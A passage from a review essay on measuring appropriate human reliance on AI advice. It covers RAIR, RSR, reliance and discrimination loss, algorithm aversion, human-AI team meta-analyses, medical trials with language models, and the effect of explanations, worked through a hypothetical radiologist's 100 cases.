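Researchers need both RAIR and RSR because a design change can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only feature-based explanations, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. A researcher who reported only one of these figures would have recommended for or against examples depending on which one they chose.

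A single score that combines good and bad advice can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the researchers caution that the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling the two apart. If advice is right more often than not, people can raise their score just by following more of it. If the coin-tosser followed the system in a random 75% of disagreements instead of 50%, his total would rise from 75 to 77.5, although he still couldn't tell which advice was good.

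Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the person and the system together do better than either would alone, which is complementary performance. They don't set a target for RAIR or RSR. In the 100 cases, a person makes 55 + 25 × RAIR + 15 × RSR correct decisions, and this total has to exceed 80. The radiologist who uses the confidence display meets this standard. A person who follows the system at random never does, however often they follow it. The participants in the hotel experiment didn't meet it, with or without explanations.

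### Three views of the same decisions

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that measured appropriate reliance by people's behaviour. They found three views of what appropriate reliance is. Ten studies took what they call the traditional view, in which reliance is judged only by whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view of Schemmer and colleagues. Two took a "dominance" view from Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

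The table applies the three views to the radiologist who uses the confidence display.

| Her first answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
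| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 13 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 2 |

On the traditional view, the user over-relies seven times and under-relies seven times, so her errors look balanced. On the appropriateness view, she over-relies only twice, because she and the system were both wrong in the other five cases. A designer would draw different conclusions from these counts. The dominance view adds another difficulty, because it uses "over-reliance" even for switching from a wrong answer to a right one.

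Researchers also tend to measure over-reliance more than under-reliance, with 13 of the 22 studies reporting the first and only eight the second. This matters because anyone can avoid over-reliance by ignoring all advice. A radiologist who never followed the system would never change a right answer to a wrong one because of it, but she would get 70 cases right instead of 86.

Another limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, mostly members of the public or online workers. In nearly half the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven studies used a simulated system instead of a real one. Novices may rarely be right when the system is wrong, which makes RSR unreliable because it is calculated from so few cases. If someone judges 16 reviews and is right where the system is wrong on only three of them, their RSR can only be 0%, 33%,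 67% or 100%.

Twenty of the studies asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice, as RAIR and RSR require. This makes people think about the case first, which many would not do at work. If the software has already marked a scan when a radiologist opens it, she has no initial answer to compare with her final one, and she may rely on the software more than two-step experiments suggest.

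Raees and Papangelis add that most of the studies measured single interactions with a system and didn't follow how reliance changes as people learn. Nearly all the measures also assume one right answer and a person who either accepts or rejects the advice. These measures are hard to apply to a system that drafts a report, because a person might keep half of the draft.

### How much reliance, and on which advice

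Suppose a third radiologist, with the same skill as the other two, follows the system in a random 75% of disagreements and gets 77.5 cases right. It is hard to say whether she relies on it too much or too little. She does worse than the system alone, which suggests she should follow it more. But on average she accepts wrong advice in 11.25 disagreements and rejects right advice in only 6.25, which suggests over-reliance is her main problem.

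Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published research. They blame the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which combines how often people follow a system with whether they follow it in the right cases. Their framework separates the two by comparing people with an ideally rational decision maker.

Measurement begins with the reliance level, the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. The third radiologist's reliance level is 75%.

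The *rational baseline* is the best result available to someone who must either always follow the system or never follow it. Always following it gives 80 and never following it gives 70, so the baseline is 80. Any result above 80 is complementary performance.

The *rational benchmark* is the result a rational person would expect if she chose between the two answers in each case, knowing how often each party is right given what she can see. With the confidence display, she would follow the system when its confidence is high and use her own answer when it is low, getting 86 cases right. She would not get all 95 cases that at least one party got right, because she could not tell which two of the system's 20 confident answers were wrong. The benchmark also sets the appropriate reliance level, which here is 50%.

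To find out why someone falls short of 86, Guo and colleagues calculate the best result a rational person could get with the same reliance level. The third radiologist follows the system in 30 of the 40 disagreements. A rational person who had to follow it 30 times would choose all 20 high-confidence cases and 10 of the low-confidence ones. She would get 18 of the high-confidence cases right. Among the low-confidence cases, she would expect to get 3.5 right of the 10 where she follows the system and 6.5 right of the 10 where she doesn't. With the 55 cases where both were right, her expected total would be 83.

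The *reliance loss* is the gap between the benchmark and this figure, 86 − 83 = 3 cases. It is the cost of following the system too often. The *discrimination loss* is the gap between this figure and the person's actual result, 83 − 77.5 = 5.5 cases. It is the cost of following the system in the wrong cases. To make experiments comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline. If *R* is the benchmark, *R*₀ the baseline, *Rᵐ* the best result at the person's reliance level and *B* her actual result, then:

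- reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 3/6 = 0.5;
- discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = 5.5/6 ≈ 0.92.

The two add up to more than 1, so she does worse than the baseline. The next table gives the results for five ways of using the system, with losses measured in cases.

| Policy in disagreements | Reliance level | Right out of 100 | RAIR | RSR | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
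|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow | 0% | 70 | 0% | 100% | 16 | 0 |
| Follow a random half | 50% | 75 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 11 |
| Follow a random three quarters | 75% | 77.5 | 75% | 25% | 3 | 5.5 |
| Always follow | 100% | 80 | 100% | 0% | 6 | 0 |
| Use the confidence display | 50% | 86 | 72% | 87% | 0 | 0 |

The coin-tosser has the right reliance level but still gets five fewer cases right than someone who always follows the system. A hospital could get the same result if it adjusted its radiologists' general trust until they followed the software in half of all disagreements. Getting the overall level right helps only if people can also tell which advice to follow.

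A discrimination loss of zero is not always a sign of skill. People who always follow the system also have a discrimination loss of zero, because they don't decide case by case whether to follow it. Their whole loss is a reliance loss.

The appropriate level of reliance also depends on what people can see. If the hospital removed the confidence display, the radiologists would have no way to tell good advice from bad. The benchmark would drop to 80, and the appropriate reliance level would rise to 100%. Without changing her behaviour, the third radiologist would go from following the system too often to following it too seldom, with a shortfall of 2.5 cases.

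Guo and colleagues suggest different remedies for the two losses. People who rely too much or too little overall may misjudge the system's accuracy, and seeing its record on new cases could correct this. People with poor discrimination may need better information about each case, or a stronger incentive to use the information they have. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people over-relied on the AI, and found that nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination. In data from Lai and Tan, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was so much better than the participants.

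The benchmark is hard to estimate. The disagreements among the 100 cases fall into two clear groups of 20, but in an experiment with hotel reviews each text may be unique. If researchers treat every review as its own category, their imaginary rational person knows every outcome in advance. In the example, she would get 95 cases right instead of 86, and the third radiologist's discrimination loss would rise from 5.5 cases to 12.5, mostly because of outcomes nobody could have predicted. Guo and colleagues use this method to get an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and test the groupings on separate data. They report that their conclusions hold under the more cautious method.

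The analysis also assumes that a rational person must choose between her own answer and the AI's. This restriction doesn't matter when there are only two possible answers, but in more open tasks a person may use the advice to reach a third answer that is better than both.

### When errors have unequal costs

In the 100-case example, all errors count equally, but in medicine a missed disease is usually much worse than a false alarm. Suppose it is nine times as bad. The system returns "all clear" on a scan that the radiologist finds suspicious. Given everything she can see, including her own suspicion, she correctly estimates that "all clear" is right in 88% of such cases.

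If she follows the advice in 100 such cases, she will miss 12 diseases, which is as bad as 108 false alarms. If she recalls all 100 patients, she will miss none and cause 88 false alarms, so she should recall them even though the system is right in 88 of the 100 cases.

The threshold comes from comparing the expected harm of each choice. Let *p* be the probability that the "all clear" is right, and count the harm of a false alarm as 1. The expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) if the radiologist follows the advice and *p* if she recalls the patient. These are equal when *p* is 0.9, so she should follow an "all clear" only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. If a missed disease were seven times as bad as a false alarm instead of nine, the threshold would be 87.5%, and she should follow the advice that she should now reject.

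A clinician should often follow advice to recall a patient even when the warning is probably false. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should recall anyone with more than a 10% chance of cancer. In the screening programme where 9 of 108 flags were correct, a flagged woman had about an 8% chance of cancer. That is just below the 10% threshold, so recalling every flagged woman would be worthwhile only if a missed cancer were more than eleven times as bad as a false alarm.

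Most of the usual measures would unfairly score the radiologist who recalls all 100 patients. On the traditional view, she under-relies 88 times. Her RAIR is 0%, because she never switches to the system's answer when it is right. Guo and colleagues avoid this by measuring results in payoffs, so researchers can weight errors differently and recalculate the baseline and the benchmark. They also favour payoffs because, if neither the person nor the AI has useful information, every reliance level gives an equally poor result, and criticising someone for being far from the ideal level would be misleading.

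### Judging the outcome or the strategy

The radiologist who recalls everyone makes a good choice each time, even though she is wrong 88 times out of 100. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names the two ways of judging her. *Outcome-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. *Strategy-graded* reliance is appropriate if the person accepted the advice when they could expect the AI to do better than they would, and rejected it otherwise. Dzindolet and colleagues' standard for misuse is strategy-graded, because it depends on what a rational decision maker would do.

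Fok and Weld raise two objections to judging reliance by its outcome. The first is that nobody can tell whether reliance was appropriate until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. The second is that the judgment can depend on luck. In their example, two people submit identical loan applications and the AI predicts that neither will default, but one does. By this standard, a loan officer who followed the advice both times relied on it appropriately in one case and inappropriately in the other, although she could not have told them apart.

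In an extreme example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the AI is wrong this time, grading reliance by outcome still counts the decision as over-reliance.

A strategy can only be as good as the information it uses, and Fok and Weld describe several kinds of information. Someone who knows only each party's past record should always follow the better one, but that strategy can never produce complementary performance. Someone who also looks at the particular case can do better. For example, experienced photographers leave the camera's automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it makes mistakes. People can also learn that some kinds of recommendation from a system are rarely wrong, and focus on checking the others.

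The radiologist who uses the confidence display relies inappropriately in nine of the 40 disagreements if she is graded by outcome, but makes no mistakes if she is graded by strategy. Someone who always follows the system also makes no mistakes of strategy if the hospital hides the display, but makes 20 if the display is visible and she ignores it.

Fok and Weld's last example supports strategy grading less than they suggest. Avery and Blake classify images with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them see at once whether it is right. When it is wrong, they classify the image themselves, Avery with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Avery's total accuracy is 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%, and Blake's is 10% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%. Fok and Weld note that both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance despite the large difference in their results. But both also follow the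 best possible strategy, so strategy grading can't distinguish them either. The example better supports another of Fok and Weld's recommendations, to judge a person and an AI together by their overall performance.

It is also unclear whose expectations should count. If the person's own expectations count, a radiologist who greatly overestimates her skill can reject excellent software and still be relying on it appropriately. Fok and Weld acknowledge that performance may suffer when people misjudge their accuracy relative to the AI's. If a well-informed observer's expectations count instead, someone has to estimate how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of the same kind. A hospital can grade outcomes as soon as the biopsy results arrive, but it can grade strategies only once it has enough similar cases to make that estimate, which could take years for a rare cancer.

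## When more trust, or near-complete reliance, is the right aim

A hospital that compares the accuracy of its software and its radiologists may find that the software is right far more often. The best strategy could then be to follow the software almost every time, and radiologists who kept overruling it would miss cancers they could have caught. Two kinds of evidence support raising trust. People often reject advice that is better than their own judgement, and people who try to use a strong system selectively tend to do worse than the system alone.

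### Why people reject good advice

Statistical formulas have beaten expert judgement in studies since the 1950s. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites an analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Yet people often prefer a human forecast, even an inferior one. Dietvorst and colleagues call this preference algorithm aversion and ran five studies to find a cause.

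In the first, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same application data. Some participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw how their own forecasts, the model's or both compared with the students' actual ranks, while others had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own next ten forecasts or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual rank.

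People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, and they earned less as a result. Their own forecasts earned $1.38 on average, while the model's would have earned $1.78. The model came close fewer than two times in ten, so their disappointment is understandable, but it didn't justify choosing worse forecasts.

In two studies with a much better model, participants ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Their forecasts were off by more than eight places on average, while the model's were off by just over four. People who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Across all five studies, 741 people saw both the model and a human forecaster perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better. As a group, these 741 people were among the least likely to choose the model.

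Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver may forgive their own shortcut for leading into a traffic jam but stop using a navigation app that makes the same error. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had no practice and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's results. Seeing human errors did not consistently reduce confidence in human forecasts.

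This is awkward for a hospital that wants to calibrate trust by displaying its software's record against biopsy results. The display would include the software's errors, which radiologists might judge more harshly than their own. Showing the radiologists' record alongside the software's would be fairer, but most of the 741 participants had seen a comparison like that and it didn't persuade them.

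In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The participants estimated quantities in an image, the popularity of songs and romantic attraction. These results are compatible with the apparently opposite finding, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in human forecasts until they saw it make mistakes.

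The preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise in forecasting. Experienced professionals relied on the algorithm's advice less than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this made them less accurate.

People's aversion to AI is small on average. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from studies of consumers and found that responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation more negative than responses to the alternative. They think this resistance depends strongly on context. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes another analysis of more than 160 studies, which found that people favoured AI only when they thought that it was more capable than humans and that the task didn't need personal treatment. For example, people were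 reluctant to rely on AI to diagnose skin cancer, although it has proved at least as good as doctors at doing so.

A radiologist is an expert, compares the software with her own judgement, and sees its mistakes. All three conditions favour under-use, so a small average level of under-use among consumers is weak evidence that she will rely on the software enough. Automation bias favours over-use, especially when she is tired or rushed, and a hospital has to observe its own staff to learn which effect is stronger.

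Outside the laboratory, the evidence of harm from under-use is weaker. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. But well-run firms might be more likely both to use algorithms and to forecast well, so the survey can't establish that the algorithms reduced the errors. Under-use is also easy to overlook. People will blame the software if a radiologist follows its wrong "all clear", but if she dismisses a correct flag, the missed cancer will look like any other unless someone checks what the software advised.

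### When the system beats the pair

Persuading people to use good advice some of the time may not be enough. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They took 370 effect sizes from these experiments, expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

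People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39. The result depended heavily on who was stronger:

- where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with *g* = +0.46;
- where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI, with *g* = −0.54.

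In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at classifying images of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classified the birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better on the reviews by accepting its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. The 90% accuracy on bird images supports this, because people who switched to the AI's answer at random would have scored between 73% and 81%.

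The effects varied widely around the average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from choices among fixed options. In the few tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive, though this could have been due to chance.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies and found a similar pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers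 at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) provides a clear case for near-complete reliance. Participants recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right 51.1% of the time without help, which is about chance, 61.9% when they saw the machine's answer, and 74.6% when they were also told that the machine was about 87% accurate. That accuracy figure was true, so a participant who accepted every answer could have expected to be right about 87% of the time.

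Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that always following the machine would have beaten average performance in all five conditions where people saw its answer. Even a rational person who kept her own answer as often as the participants did would have scored lower than someone who always followed the machine. They therefore judged the experiment poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

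Participants in Lai and Tan's study also chose badly when to disagree with the machine. Those who saw its answer together with a heat map of influential words followed that answer 78.7% of the time and were right 72.5% of the time. These figures imply that only about 3.4 of their 21.3 disagreements per 100 reviews, or 16%, were correct. The machine was wrong on 13% of reviews overall, so they would have done nearly as well by choosing at random which answers to reject.

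When there are two possible answers and all errors are equally serious, simple arithmetic supports near-complete reliance on a highly accurate system. Overruling the system is right only when the system is wrong. Suppose software errs on 2 scans in 100. A radiologist who overrules it on four of those scans can at best correct both errors and introduce two new ones, so she makes at least as many errors as the software. In general, anyone who overrules a system in more than twice as many cases as it gets wrong will do worse than the system.

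### Trials with language models

Randomised trials in medicine have begun to make the same comparison for language models. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4, first released in 2023. They instructed the model to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the clinician's and comment on both. Some clinicians saw the model's analysis before making their own, and others saw it afterwards.

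*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 lay people in the UK. Each read a description of symptoms, named the conditions that might explain them and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use, such as an internet search.

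| Measure | Person without the model | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' diagnostic score | 75% | 87% | 85% if the model went first, 82% if it went second |
| Lay people naming a relevant condition | Better than with the model | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Lay people choosing the right action | About the same as with the model | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The clinicians came close to the model's score, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. An earlier trial used the same cases with an unmodified model and found no significant benefit to doctors, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues credit the improvement to the structured comparison. But among clinicians who saw the model's analysis second, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, while they rose in 52.

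Results elsewhere in medicine vary widely. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a model's standard output improved physicians' accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Students have more to gain because they know less, but this also makes them less able to notice when the model is wrong.

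Telling the lay people to trust the models completely would not have closed the gap, even though their results look like an extreme case of under-reliance. The models scored 94.9% when researchers gave them the full description, but mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct, so a participant who copied down every suggestion would have been wrong about most of them.

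"AI alone" therefore has to mean the AI with the information it will receive in practice. Software that reads a scan directly from the scanner may perform about as well in use as it did in testing. A chatbot that depends on a worried person's description is a different system from the one that scored 94.9%, and its users should trust it less.

### Whether the error rate still applies

The argument for near-complete reliance is sound when the task is specified, the error rate has been measured, and the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The conclusion can change if some errors do more harm than others, as when a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm. Otherwise, anyone who rejects the argument has to say which of its conditions fails in practice.

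Near-complete reliance requires that the machine's measured error rate still apply where it is used, and this is the condition most likely to fail. Lai and Tan's machine was 87% accurate at telling genuine from fake reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, and paid online workers wrote the fakes. They warn against assuming the same accuracy elsewhere. A real fraudster could copy a genuine review word for word, and analysis of the text alone would not expose it.

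Tests of AI on medical cases have similar limits. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites research in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones, which it may have encountered in training. It also cites a review of 83 studies in which generative models averaged 52.1% accuracy, well below expert physicians. Many of those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems, whose error rates still need to be measured on cases they have not seen before.

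Some writers already argue for removing doctors from certain decisions. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports on a 2026 article arguing that AI alone may soon provide better care on five cognitive tasks than doctors working alone or in control of AI. Two of the article's four authors hold commercial positions in autonomous care. *Beyond autonomy* argues for AI as a teammate instead. It notes that Google DeepMind's diagnostic system AMIE surpassed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria, but in text conversations with unlimited time and no real patients.

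These objections limit where high trust applies, but they don't show that a radiologist's own judgement is better, because a new scanner may confuse her as well. If nobody has measured her error rate or the software's under the new conditions, the hospital can't assume that overruling the software is the cautious choice.

### Shared errors and accountability

A second objection is that people who rely on the same system will repeat its errors. Suppose two radiologists read every scan, and each misses 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, only 1 cancer in 100 will get past both. Now suppose both follow software that misses 5%. Each radiologist misses half as many cancers as before, but together they now miss 5 in 100 instead of 1, because both miss the same ones.

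Human errors are also related, since some cancers are hard for anyone to see, so the real loss would be smaller. Using a different model as the second reader may not restore independence. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from another family check their AI agents' work, but they caution that different families may still make similar errors. A model can also copy the person it is supposed to check. In a sample of cases from Everett, Bunning and colleagues' trial, the model was supposed to list diagnoses independently, but its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the model went first.

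Trials that score people one at a time can't detect this drawback. It gives the hospital a reason to have one of its two readers work without the software, but doesn't give an individual radiologist a reason to overrule the software on a particular scan.

Accountability raises a different problem. Lai and Tan cite a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges must know the limitations of risk assessment tools and may not use one of them, COMPAS, to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe a sentence is. epocrates notes that medical regulation and liability also assume a supervising human. A radiologist who accepts every recommendation is legally responsible for decisions she has not really made.

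That is unfair to her and may mislead patients, who think a doctor has assessed their scans. But overruling the software more often might only add errors. If the software is that good, the hospital could openly automate the decision and take responsibility for it. If the law or the patients require a human judgement, she needs the time and authority to make one, and the hospital should accept that this may reduce accuracy somewhat.

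### Loss of skill

A person who follows a system for years may lose the ability to work without it, and so be less able to take over when it fails or to notice that it has become worse. Everett, Bunning and colleagues name this "deskilling" as a risk, though their trial did not test for it. The studies in *AutoAnalysis* don't settle whether it happens either, because the paper's estimates measure how people perform with AI, not how they perform later without it.

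The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who look for precancerous growths in the bowel. After they began using AI for some examinations, they found growths less often in examinations without it. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics or their patients could explain some of the decline. It still measured the right outcome, how well people perform without AI.

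AI can also build skill, depending on how people use it. He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis with 336 medical students, some of whom had AI during training, while making diagnoses, or both. Training with AI and assistance from AI each improved diagnosis, and students who had both were the most accurate. However, these students were still learning, whereas the endoscopists already had skills they could lose.

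If skill does decline under a policy of near-complete reliance, the policy gradually becomes less safe, because its safety depended partly on that skill. A hospital could respond by having its radiologists read a random sample of scans before they see the software's answer. This would keep them in practice and let the hospital keep measuring both error rates. It would take extra time, and some cancers might be missed if the radiologists' unaided answers were final, so the hospital should run the software on those scans afterwards.

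### High trust that depends on performance

If a system is right in 99 of every 100 cases of a certain kind, trust that matches its trustworthiness is very high for those cases. A designer who wants calibrated trust will then recommend nearly the same thing to users as one who wants as much trust as possible. The two disagree once performance drops, because only the first wants users to trust the system less.

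More trust can improve decisions even when the increase doesn't depend on the machine's performance. Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that their machine was about 50% accurate. These participants followed it more than those told nothing about its accuracy, and they got more reviews right because the machine was really 87% accurate. The statement should have discouraged reliance, and it would presumably have increased reliance just as much if it had been true. When Lai and Tan added that the machine was correct "5 out of 10 times", the extra reliance and the gain in accuracy largely disappeared.

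## What explanations do to trust and reliance

Lai and Tan's participants chose almost at random which of the machine's answers to reject, even when a heat map showed them the words that had most influenced each answer. Researchers who develop explanations hope that people who can see how a model reached its answer will know when to overrule it. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme to develop such explanations, with the aim of helping users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*).

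### How an explanation is supposed to help

Suppose the radiologist's software flags a scan and displays a heat map showing that it relied mainly on a bright spot near the edge of the image. She recognises the spot as a metal marker that a technician put on the patient's skin. Because the explanation has let her find this fault in the software's reasoning, she ignores the flag and reads the scan herself.

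A well-known experiment by Ribeiro and others seemed to confirm the hope that explanations help people judge whether to trust a model. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes how Ribeiro's team deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. The model learned to look for snow, and people trusted it less after seeing explanations of its answers. But these people were judging whether to trust the model at all, which is easier than deciding whether to follow it on a particular photograph. A heat map centred on snow shows that the model's method is bad, but its answer for that photograph may still be correct.

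When the fault is less obvious, any of the steps can fail. The radiologist may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the software is competent. Fok and Weld cite several studies where this happened, including one where the quality of the explanations made no difference. She may skip the explanation because checking it takes almost as long as reading the scan. Or she may study it carefully and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. If there are more than two possible answers, she also has to find the right one after rejecting the wrong one.

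### Explanations and measured trust

Explainability and trust were only weakly correlated in a meta-analysis by Atf and Lewis, though many designers have hoped that explanations would make people trust a system more. The meta-analysis combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, most of them about AI that classifies or predicts rather than generating text. The correlation was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so differences in explainability would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, but moderate correlations start at 0.3 on the scale they cite.

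The results also varied between studies, and Atf and Lewis attribute about 78% of this variation to real differences between the studies rather than chance. Their figures imply that the correlation could be close to zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others. They describe a project in Vienna in which local people helped design a carbon footprint calculator. The participants appreciated the detailed explanations of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because it was built by researchers rather than a company.

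A correlation between explanations and trust can't show whether explanations do what DARPA wanted. Perfect explanations would make people trust good systems more and bad systems less. In a sample with equal numbers of good and bad systems, the average effect on trust could be zero. Atf and Lewis quote a similar point from Rudin and others, who say that models people can understand may also produce distrust, because they "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". To test for this effect, researchers need to compare how people respond when the system is right and when it is wrong.

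### Predicting a system's mistakes from heat maps

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether heat maps, which they call saliency maps, help people learn how a model behaves. They recruited 64 people with a technical background and used a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. For 14 new photographs, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat (seven photographs) or a horse (the other seven). Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half the participants also saw heat maps on those 12 examples, but nobody saw one on the new photograph. Participants earned 50 pence for each correct prediction.

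People who saw heat maps predicted the network's behaviour correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. That is about one extra correct prediction in 18, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. Heat maps made no difference to how confident people were in their predictions.

Participants expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in only 42.9%. These figures combine participants who saw heat maps with those who didn't, so the gap can't be attributed to the heat maps. The low accuracy is also partly artificial, since the researchers deliberately chose 14 photographs on which the network was right only 6 times. Still, the network had been right on half of the examples participants saw, so their predictions were more optimistic than those examples warranted.

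Participants were much better at predicting the network's successes than its errors. Their predictions were right 79.4% of the time when the network had correctly detected an animal, 46.9% when it had detected one that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it had missed one. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the study to compare these situations. Still, users who can't predict a system's errors will struggle to know when to overrule it.

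The heat maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw heat maps, 84% of the listed features were ones a map can mark, such as legs or an outline. The figure was 55% among those who saw no heat maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. Lighting and contrast may also affect a network's answer, but they belong to the whole image, so a heat map can't point to them. It also can't point to something the network has missed. When the network missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little. A radiologist would have the same difficulty if a network wrongly reported that a scan was clear.

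### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) identifies a problem in earlier experiments that had credited explanations with improving decisions. In all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than the participants, with or without its help. People could therefore have improved just by following the AI more often, whether or not they understood the explanations.

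Bansal and colleagues removed this shortcut by matching the AI's accuracy to people's. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, and those who passed a short test went on to the main experiment. Some judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, and others did the same with 50 Amazon book reviews. Unassisted people in pilot studies had been right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews, so the researchers selected reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time. The third task had 20 four-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People had scored 67% on this task alone, and the AI scored 65%.

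About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help, and others saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, either for the AI's top answer, for its top two answers, or for one or two answers depending on its confidence. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For the law questions, they were arguments of one or two sentences, which a researcher wrote because no automatic method could produce reasonable ones. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right. They earned more for correct answers, and on the reviews they earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which nobody could do by always following the AI.

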